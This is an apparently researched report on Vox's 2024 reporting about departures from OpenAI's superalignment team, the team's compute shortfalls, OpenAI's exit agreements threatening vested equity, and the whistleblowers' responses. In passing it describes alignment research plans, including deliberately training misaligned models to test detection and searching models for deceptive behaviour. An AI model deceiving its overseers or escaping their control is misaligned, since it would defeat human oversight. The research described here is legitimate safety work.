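# Vox Future Perfect's 2024 coverage of AI risk: OpenAI's exit agreements and California's SB 1047

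## What was Future Perfect, and what did it report about the departures from OpenAI's safety team?

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It covers the world's largest problems, including poverty, pandemics, factory farming and artificial intelligence, and is inspired by effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with limited resources. In 2024 two of its writers, Sigal Samuel and Kelsey Piper, reported on OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Samuel wrote about why the company's safety researchers were leaving. Piper wrote about the agreements OpenAI asked them to sign when they left, and US senators later cited Vox's reporting in letters. Both writers also covered SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

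### The section, its donors and its parent company's deal with OpenAI

Vox launched Future Perfect in October 2018 with foundation money; Nieman Lab reported a Rockefeller Foundation grant of $380,000 over 14 months. The wiki entry *Future Perfect* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum, lists James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–2023) as later major donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who was for a time one of the movement's best-known donors, also gave to Vox through a nonprofit. The ethics statement on Vox's *Kelsey Piper* author page says that foundations and individual donors fund the section in part, that Vox makes editorial decisions separately from fundraising and commercial considerations, and that writers may cover organisations to which they have personally donated, with disclosure where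 relevant.

Piper founded the effective altruism student group at Stanford before joining Vox in 2018, according to the Improve the News Foundation's profile *Kelsey Piper*. She announced the new section on the movement's forum in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect*, where she wrote that publicity might spread watered-down versions of effective altruism's ideas and that very fast growth might leave newcomers with outdated career advice. Samuel had been religion editor at the *Atlantic*, and Interfaith America's *Sigal Samuel* describes her main subject as the future of consciousness, including the ethics of advances in AI and neuroscience.

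On 29 May 2024, however, Vox's owner, Vox Media, announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) said that ChatGPT would draw on journalism from Vox, *The Verge*, *New York Magazine* and the group's other titles, with attribution and referrals back to them. It also said that OpenAI would use Vox Media's archives to "enhance its technology". Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the deal ran for several years and let OpenAI license the archives to train its models. Vox Media would use OpenAI's tools in a shopping guide and in its data platform for targeting advertising. The announcement did not include a price.

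Later Vox Media articles about OpenAI disclose that the company is "one of several publishers that have signed partnership agreements with OpenAI" and that its reporting "remains editorially independent". The partnership became public twelve days after Samuel's article on the safety team, so readers of that article had no such notice. Any motive the deal gave people at Vox would have been to go easy on OpenAI. A sceptical reader has more reason to watch for a bias towards believing people who worry about AI for the reasons effective altruists do.

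### OpenAI before the departures

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later. It called the arm a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn returns only up to a ceiling. The nonprofit owned the company, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. A former colleague of Altman told a Vox Media podcast that Altman had explicitly said OpenAI started as a nonprofit to keep the technology at arm's length from investors. The capped-profit design lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance profit against a mission. Vox Media reported that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion.

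The board used its power once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Hundreds of employees then threatened to resign, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part, and he and several of the others involved left the board. Lawfare interpreted the board's complaint as being about safety, since the directors doubted that Altman would share safety-related information candidly.

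A law firm later investigated Altman's dismissal. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* that the firm had exonerated him and found the dismissal unjustified. But the inquiry ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the lawyers examined, which weakens the finding as support for Altman.

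Sutskever also led OpenAI's superalignment team with Jan Leike, and Samuel went on to describe its collapse. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Developers at the time steered their models largely through human feedback, which works only while people can judge whether the model has done well. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike argued that existing methods would fail because people would not be able to supervise systems far more intelligent than themselves.

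Their four-year plan was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to work on the problem at great scale. To train it, they would have AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. They would then automatically search its behaviour and internal workings for signs of trouble. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

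All of this needs compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which AI runs. OpenAI publicly promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. That meant a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, not of whatever it might buy later. OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment in general and expected "many teams" to contribute, but it announced the pledge and the new team together, and most readers connected the two.

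### "I lost trust"

Sutskever and Leike announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Samuel's article, *"I Lost Trust": Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, appeared three days later. She counted at least five more safety-conscious employees who had quit or been pushed out since the failed firing. According to The Decoder's account of her report, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Cullen O'Keefe had resigned, and OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.

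Sources familiar with OpenAI told Samuel that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman. A joke on social media at the time, "What did Ilya see?", supposed that Sutskever had left because he saw something horrifying in the lab, perhaps a system that could destroy humanity. Samuel wrote that the answer may have less to do with pessimism about technology than with pessimism about people, and about Altman in particular.

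An unnamed person with inside knowledge described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one" to her. Her sources accused Altman of manipulation and of acting against his own public statements on safety. The critic she could quote by name was Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He had joined hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He told her he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", and the article's headline uses his words.

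Samuel wrote that few sources were named because OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose their equity. Kokotajlo had refused. This explains the anonymity, but the anonymous testimony is still hard to check. Two of the seven people on the list had not chosen to leave, so their exits are weak evidence of whether they trusted anyone. Readers in May 2024 had to judge the others' motives from what Kokotajlo and some unnamed insiders said, and from Leike's public statements.

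On the day Samuel's article appeared, Leike wrote in a series of posts on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and at times "struggling for compute". His posts fit Samuel's account in that they describe no frightening discovery. But her sources complained about Altman's character, while Leike complained about the company's priorities and shortages of computing power. A researcher might leave over Leike's complaints without having any view of Altman's character.

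Altman conceded part of Leike's criticism. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe* quotes his reply, "he's right we have a lot more to do", and his promise that the company would do it. Most of the staff had sided with Altman six months earlier, which The Decoder took as a sign that distrust of him was not widespread. Samuel had claimed only that safety-minded employees distrusted him, so her article is best read as a report on a small group within an otherwise largely loyal company.

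### What later reporting added

Four days after Samuel's article, Kahn (2024) added detail to the complaint about compute in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for *Fortune*. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the superalignment team told him that it had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got a far smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity researchers can request between budget rounds. The team published some work, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

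Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing of the shortages, which bears on Samuel's thesis. Five said the worst came after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. By their account, the failed attempt to remove Altman broke the team. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was missing its target well before that attempt, and the November crisis explains less than it seems to.

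Two years later, the *New Yorker* published an estimate of the shortfall. According to Tech Brew, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that it had received about 1–2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. Some of these people may also have talked to Kahn, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

The figure can't be compared directly with the 20%, because the two are shares of different totals. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its July 2023 compute over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If it meant 5% a year, and OpenAI's total compute had grown two and a half times since the promise, then 2% of the new total would equal 5% of the old one, and the company could have argued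 that it was on schedule. That reading is generous, and a passage from the *New Yorker* makes it hard to believe. According to the article, which thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI #16* quotes at length, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had thought the company was keeping its promise, she would presumably have said so. OpenAI does dispute one part of the story, the researchers' belief that it was saving the better chips for work that made money.

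The same investigation produced the best evidence yet for Samuel's claim about Altman, at least where Sutskever is concerned. Before the firing, Sutskever compiled memos for the board on Altman's conduct. One opens with a list of what he saw as Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour, and the first item is "Lying". He concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The answer to "What did Ilya see?" therefore seems to have been mostly messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in the memos, only many incidents that a reader might dismiss individually. thezvi, who is no admirer of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but somewhat inclined to make things look suspicious.

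People kept leaving through the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), also in *Fortune*, reported Kokotajlo's August estimate that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, the cofounder who had been given Leike's role in May. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than anything coordinated. He had left in April himself, so he was estimating from outside the company, and he told Goldman that he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

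Kokotajlo's suspicions about those reasons complicate Samuel's contrast between fear of the technology and distrust of people. He thought that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unready for what would follow. On his view the two worries were one, since doubts about a chief executive's candour become urgent only if the technology he is building is both near and dangerous. Samuel was right that nobody had produced evidence of a secret, dangerous system to explain the exits, but for Kokotajlo at least, pessimism about the technology made the distrust worth resigning over.

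### Whether OpenAI had good reason to reorganise

After Leike left, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's direction in a joint post on X. According to Kahn's summary, they wanted more effort put into testing the models OpenAI was building and less into theories about how to make later ones safe. They wrote of "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step".

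This argument has some merit. Nobody in 2024 could run an experiment on a superintelligent system, and a separate team for future dangers can drift away from the engineers who will have to act on its findings. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. In May 2024 OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee to make recommendations across all its projects, and in August it named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". A head count of people assigned to AGI also leaves out everyone who worked on the safety of existing products. In the week after Samuel's article, Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*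 that "many dozens" of employees were still working on AI safety.

Some prominent researchers thought OpenAI would lose little of value in any case. In 2024 Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all held that the safety community was overhyping the threat to humanity and that AGI was decades away. On that view, moving people from speculative dangers to present ones is good management. But Goldman also pointed out that some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models, for example to stop them writing malware, had come from researchers working on AGI safety. If so, the two kinds of work were less separate than either side made them out to be.

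The most direct rebuttal came in 2026, after the *New Yorker* article, from an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon. He wrote that the alignment team still existed and was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI", and that when a team dissolves, it "usually has more to do with people than functions". Asked whether anyone there still worked on existential dangers, he said they did, to the same extent as the original superalignment team, and mentioned the search for deceptive behaviour in models. thezvi, who reproduces the exchange, accepts that the work is real and worth doing but doubts that it would ever be enough to control a superintelligence.

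Roon's account may well be accurate for 2026, but it doesn't cover the ten months when the superalignment team existed and asked for chips it didn't get. The reorganisation would be easier to accept as a change of method if OpenAI had first provided the promised compute and then moved it along with the people, but no one has shown that it did. OpenAI has also repeated the pattern on a small scale. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had split up the team and transferred its seven employees.

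### Samuel on public consent

In an October 2024 newsletter, Samuel (2024) argued that the public should have a say in whether companies build superintelligent AI at all. She compared the question to the debate over sending messages into space to reach extraterrestrials. People disagree about whether a reply would bring useful knowledge or conquest, but either outcome would affect all of civilisation, so some have called for democratic deliberation before anyone transmits. She cited a Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all", and applied it to AI as she would to nuclear or chemical weapons.

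Samuel first addressed the objection that people consent to AI by using it. The objection is not strong, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed at most to the chatbot, and people who never use one have agreed to nothing. It is harder to say what "decided by all" would mean in practice, when the companies are in a few countries and the effects would reach every other. Unlike the May article, this piece was advocacy. Its argument doesn't depend on that article's anonymous sources, because under Samuel's principle even a perfectly candid chief executive with a fully funded safety team would have no right to make the decision alone.

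## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and how could they cost a former employee their equity?

On 17 May 2024, the day Samuel's article appeared, Vox also published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), about the promise of silence that had kept most of Samuel's sources anonymous. Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to people who left. Its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company for life, and its nondisclosure clause required them to keep certain information secret, including the agreement itself. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

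Piper described the agreement in that article but did not reproduce it. Kokotajlo was the only former employee she named as having refused to sign. She concluded that the agreement explained why former staff weren't talking, and that OpenAI's interest in outside oversight could not have been very deep. After publication, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources understood it to be, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

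Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones, so readers could compare her descriptions with the contracts. It added the signing deadlines, the emails in which OpenAI pressed people to sign, a separate threat to stop them selling their equity, and the names of the executives who had signed the paperwork. Most of her descriptions are accurate, though in a few places the contracts' wording is narrower than her summary.

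### How the terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. A quarter of a grant vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Holding companies with "Aestas" in their names issued the units, and OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set out what happened to an employee's units when they left.

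Under that agreement, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company. If they didn't sign, the company would cut their units to zero, including vested ones, and could demand back any profits it had paid out on them since the departure. Piper wrote on X that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had thought much about this line when they joined. An employee who did notice it would probably have expected to give up only the right to sue.

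The release turned out to contain a good deal more. In the standard exit papers, OpenAI (2024) first reminded leavers in a letter that they had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units. The general release that went with it gave them only one thing in return for signing, which was permission to keep those units. They gave up legal claims of almost every kind, including claims about discrimination and retaliation, and they accepted several further duties:

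- They had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of these passed it on.
- They could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This clause had no end date.
- They could not interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers or investors.
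- If OpenAI established that they had broken these terms, it could recover the equity, along with damages and its legal fees.

People who signed the release could still give information to government agencies and use rights under labour law that no contract can remove. The ban on disparagement was also slightly narrower than the ban on all criticism that Piper described, because it covered only statements likely to damage the company's reputation. But it could still cover a safety researcher's public argument that OpenAI was being reckless with a dangerous technology, since that would damage the company's reputation if people believed it.

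The release also lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. Vox reviewed two cases in which OpenAI pressed people to meet the shorter deadline. When one former employee asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI replied by email that it required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

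*OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a review of the published documents in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI gave people more time whenever they held out. The seven-day deadline was therefore more a way to pressure people than a real cut-off, but someone who had just resigned and had not yet found a lawyer had no way of knowing that.

One man hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first version. In the next set of papers, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that, unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". A tender event is an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity can sell it. OpenAI's units could not change hands without the company's consent, so in practice holders could only sell them at these events. The holding-company agreement let the manager, another OpenAI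 entity, decide who could take part. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The statement left unclear whether this applied to people who had refused to sign, and Piper could not find out who had approved the threat.

Piper also reported that the company could, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it terminated. The Aestas, LLC agreement is narrower than that, giving OpenAI this discretion only over people it had removed as members on certain grounds, such as misconduct amounting to "Cause" or a good-faith finding that their membership was materially adverse to the company's interests. The end of someone's employment was not in itself one of these grounds, though a company could try to stretch "materially adverse" to cover a prominent critic.

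Another clause allowed the company to buy out a former employee's units at any time, for cash at fair market value. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's official figure for fair market value was $0. If so, the company could have taken the units without paying anything.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer called Dana resigns from OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million. The terms in this example are the ones in the documents.

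If Dana signs within the week, she keeps all her units and may be able to sell them at the next tender offer. But she can't disparage OpenAI or tell her friends that she agreed not to.

If she refuses, her units fall from $2 million to zero after the 60 days. Alternatively, OpenAI can let her keep the units but exclude her from every tender offer, leaving her with $2 million on paper that she can't spend.

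Suppose instead that she signs, and a year later publishes an essay attacking OpenAI's safety record. The company can take her to arbitration in San Francisco. If it proves a breach, it can take back the units. The release also set no limit on damages, so she might owe more than the $2 million she started with.

Dana doesn't know when she decides whether OpenAI would carry out its threat. If she puts the chance at one in four, refusing to sign costs her $500,000 on average, in exchange for the freedom to say things she may never want to say. Most people would sign. If a hundred people in her position all sign and keep quiet, OpenAI never has to cancel any units, and its leaders can truthfully say they have never clawed back anyone's vested equity. (A clawback is when a company takes back pay or equity someone has already earned.) The record would show no clawbacks whether the threat was empty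 or had worked every time. OpenAI could also shut someone out of tender offers without changing that record, because the person would technically still own the units.

Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed the exit agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed.

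### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo faced the same choice as Dana in April 2024 and refused to sign. That June, he wrote in a public statement, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, that the paperwork and his communications with the company had made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that being able to speak up later mattered more. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted this, and they parted ways.

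TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo himself found it hard to value, but wrote online that it would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that he meant net worth with the equity included, so the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. He wasn't sure at the time what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and admitted he was a bit scared of media attention.

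Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units. After Piper's articles, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. The memo did not name him, but the promise covered him because he was a former employee with vested units who had not signed. The memo did not promise that he could take part in any future tender offer.

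His sacrifice was still real, because when he refused to sign, he believed he had lost the money, and OpenAI had given him good reason to believe it. His case is consistent with the company's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, but it is weak evidence for that claim because his 60 days had not run out when Piper's first article appeared.

### What Altman signed and what he said he knew

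On 18 May, the day after that article, Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said his team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

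The documents that Piper published four days later carried the names of four executives.

| Document | What it meant for vested units | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Exit letter, 2024 | The leaver had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel |
| General release, 2024 | Keeping them was the only payment for signing, and OpenAI could recover them after a breach | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
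| Holding-company agreement, 10 April 2023 | The company cancelled them if there was no release, and chose who could sell | Sam Altman, chief executive |

Altman's name appears three times on the signature page of the holding-company agreement. He signed as head of the entity that managed the company and, under a power of attorney, for its members, so in effect he signed for both sides.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the agreement and could have read it, but not that he read the 60-day clause on page 51. Gizmodo therefore went too far when it wrote that the papers "suggest Altman did know". The clause also doesn't mention criticism. A close reader would have learned that departing employees had to waive their legal claims or lose their units, but not that OpenAI's staff had put a lifelong promise of silence into the waiver.

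If by "this" Altman meant that OpenAI was threatening departing employees to keep them quiet, his signature is compatible with his account. If he meant that the company could cancel vested equity at all, he was denying knowledge of a power in a contract he had signed thirteen months earlier. Piper asked OpenAI whether there was a contradiction and got no answer. She wrote, more cautiously than Gizmodo, that the documents complicated the leadership's claims and that it was hard to understand how executives could have signed them without realising what was going on.

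Mowshowitz went further, arguing that lawyers don't slip a clause this unusual into a company's founding documents without consulting the people in charge. He also included a remark that Altman can't have believed former employees were all signing away their right to criticise OpenAI for nothing in return. Both arguments are reasonable but circumstantial, and the second holds only if Altman knew that people were signing such promises.

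The case against Kwon is stronger. His signature was on a short letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, wrote that the team had caught it about a month before the message, and took the blame for how long it had lasted. But Lightcap had signed papers with the old language as late as 29 April 2024, which by Kwon's account was around the time the team noticed the problem or shortly after. Mowshowitz attributes an earlier date to OpenAI. If that date is right, the company noticed in February and kept sending out the threat for another two months.

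### How unusual and how enforceable the terms were

Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. The one she quoted, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Piper also wrote on X that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies.

Someone who drafts such agreements for a living contacted Mowshowitz, before reading Piper's second article, to argue that OpenAI had mostly followed standard practice. This person thought that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause. But they thought it was unfair to turn a "release of claims" into a secret, lifelong ban on criticism, and they called the seven-day deadline highly unusual, since 21 days is more typical.

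It is less clear whether the terms would have held up in court. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, written by a lawyer, argues that they were completely unenforceable, with two exceptions. Under general contract law, it says, a company can't impose new duties on someone without giving something new in exchange, and employees already had a right to their vested units. A general release, as people commonly understand the term, also covers lawsuits, not speech. The terms might be enforceable if the original contract defined "general release" more broadly, or if OpenAI offered departing employees some extra benefit for their silence. The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts.

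Both exceptions can be checked against the published documents. The standard release offered no extra benefit, only the units that people already had. The holding-company agreement describes the release as covering claims up to the date of departure, which favours the employees. However, it also requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI could have argued that this let it add whatever it wanted. It could also have argued that staff never had an unconditional right to their units, since they had accepted the 60-day condition when they joined. The second argument seems stronger to me, though it would justify requiring staff to waive claims more easily than requiring them to stay silent.

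Leopold Aschenbrenner's case was different. By his account, as Mowshowitz summarises it, OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity vested and offered him close to a million dollars' worth if he signed the exit documents. He refused. The offer may have been unpleasant, but OpenAI was at least proposing to pay for his silence with equity he did not already own.

Commenters at the time also pointed to a National Labor Relations Board decision against separation agreements with clauses like these, and to a California statute that protects people who disclose unlawful conduct at work. Neither would have done much to protect former employees who complained about AI safety. The Board's decision concerns employees' collective rights, which OpenAI's release already exempted. The California statute covers unlawful conduct, and a company can neglect the risks of future AI without breaking any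 law.

People also disagreed about how much the release prohibited. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* read the ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships as covering almost anything that might harm its business. A ban that broad would have been alarming for former staff who had gone on to regulate or evaluate AI companies. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. His reading fits the text better, because the clause lists employees, suppliers and investors but not regulators or the public. The clause might still have applied to someone who urged a job candidate to turn OpenAI down. Hilton also called OpenAI's tactics "highly inappropriate". He thought that enforcing an agreement would have looked so bad for OpenAI that the agreements'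 main effect depended on how bound each person felt.

Beth Barnes, who signed an exit agreement and went on to found the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in the same discussion that it had probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her selling it. Lawyers had since told her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She thought researchers stayed quiet mainly for other reasons, including AI companies' informal power over people who want to work with them and the ordinary confidentiality agreements that stop staff from revealing what they saw at work. Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and it still bound him after he refused to sign anything on leaving.

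## What changed after the exit agreements were published?

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism for most former employees. The company took another month to change its rules on who could sell their equity, and its staff remained bound by confidentiality agreements. Reporters, former employees and members of Congress pressed the company that summer, so Vox can claim credit for only some of the changes.

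### The May release

On 22 May 2024, the day Vox published the leaked documents, Altman and several other executives answered questions about the exit contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit papers and sent former employees the memo promising not to cancel their vested units. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the former employees had signed.

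In a statement that Quartz reproduced, OpenAI promised to release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Someone who had bargained for OpenAI's promise might want to keep it, but the company could have let each of them choose. The standard release bound only the employee, so those with a mutual clause had probably negotiated it individually and were most likely senior people. The exception may therefore have covered only a few people, though some of them probably knew a lot about the company.

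Altman said his team was already fixing the paperwork before Vox wrote about it, so OpenAI might have changed its future contracts anyway. Vox more likely influenced OpenAI's decision to release people who had already signed, which came six days after Piper's first article. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since that article appeared. Vox seems to have influenced OpenAI partly by telling its employees about terms that signers were forbidden to discuss.

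### Who could sell

OpenAI had promised not to cancel former employees' units, but it remained unclear whether they could sell them. CNBC covered this question on 11 June in an article that Newsio (2024) republished. By then, OpenAI had held three tender offers, in mid-2021, in spring 2023 and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees could typically sell only months after current staff. Nearly two years passed between the first and second rounds, so exclusion from even one could mean a long wait.

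Later that month OpenAI changed the rules so that current and former employees could take part in share sales on equal terms, and people who had joined competitors would no longer be excluded, according to a CNBC report of 24 June on Newsio (2024). The change is hard to reconcile with what a spokesperson had told Piper in May, that former employees could sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That statement might have been true of those OpenAI allowed to sell, but Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offerings had penalised people who joined competitors.

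Some differences remained. Current staff would come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. CNBC also noted, in the version on Newsio, that the new document did not cover "donation rounds", in which OpenAI let current employees give vested equity to charity and get a tax benefit.

Even so, the change was substantial. By December, Fortune was discussing whether three leaders of the rival company Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might sell any OpenAI shares they owned. Dana, the invented engineer, could now refuse to sign, keep her units and expect to sell them at the next round. She would still be relying on a policy, though, which a company can reverse more easily than a contract.

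### "A right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, while the argument over tender offers was going on, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. About half the signers were anonymous, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* noted, and three eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help when the danger is not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

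- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would support "a culture of open criticism".
- They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

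The first demand targets almost exactly the practice Piper had reported, and OpenAI had already granted most of it. The fourth goes much further, because it would let people break ordinary confidentiality. A company could reasonably object that a single employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and might publish something useful to thieves. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. A company hotline doesn't meet the second demand, which would have brought in regulators and outside experts.

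Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for offering few specifics. Kokotajlo's only concrete allegation to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but the allegation was largely right. According to a congressional letter that August, Microsoft later reversed its denial. The letter described a 2022 test in India that OpenAI's safety board had not approved.

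Platformer also objected that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. This criticism is stronger, because confidentiality can explain why the signers described so few incidents, but it didn't prevent them from proposing how a careful company should test its models.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July the whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler, dated 1 July, they alleged "systemic violations" of federal law. They relied on a rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break that rule, so the fact that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity would not be a complete defence.

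The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses in OpenAI's agreements had no exemption for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to keep the agreements secret and waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The first allegation doesn't obviously fit the 2024 release that Vox published, because that document let signers give information to government agencies. But the whistleblowers also complained about employment and severance agreements, which may not have had that exemption.

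They told Gensler that enforcement was "critical" even if OpenAI was already reforming. It is unclear whether the SEC acted. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote that OpenAI had backed down in Kokotajlo's case because of media coverage, and that the law had offered "scant protection". They would probably have put this differently if the SEC had penalised OpenAI by then, but the SEC could still have investigated, since it normally keeps investigations confidential.

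### What Congress took from Vox

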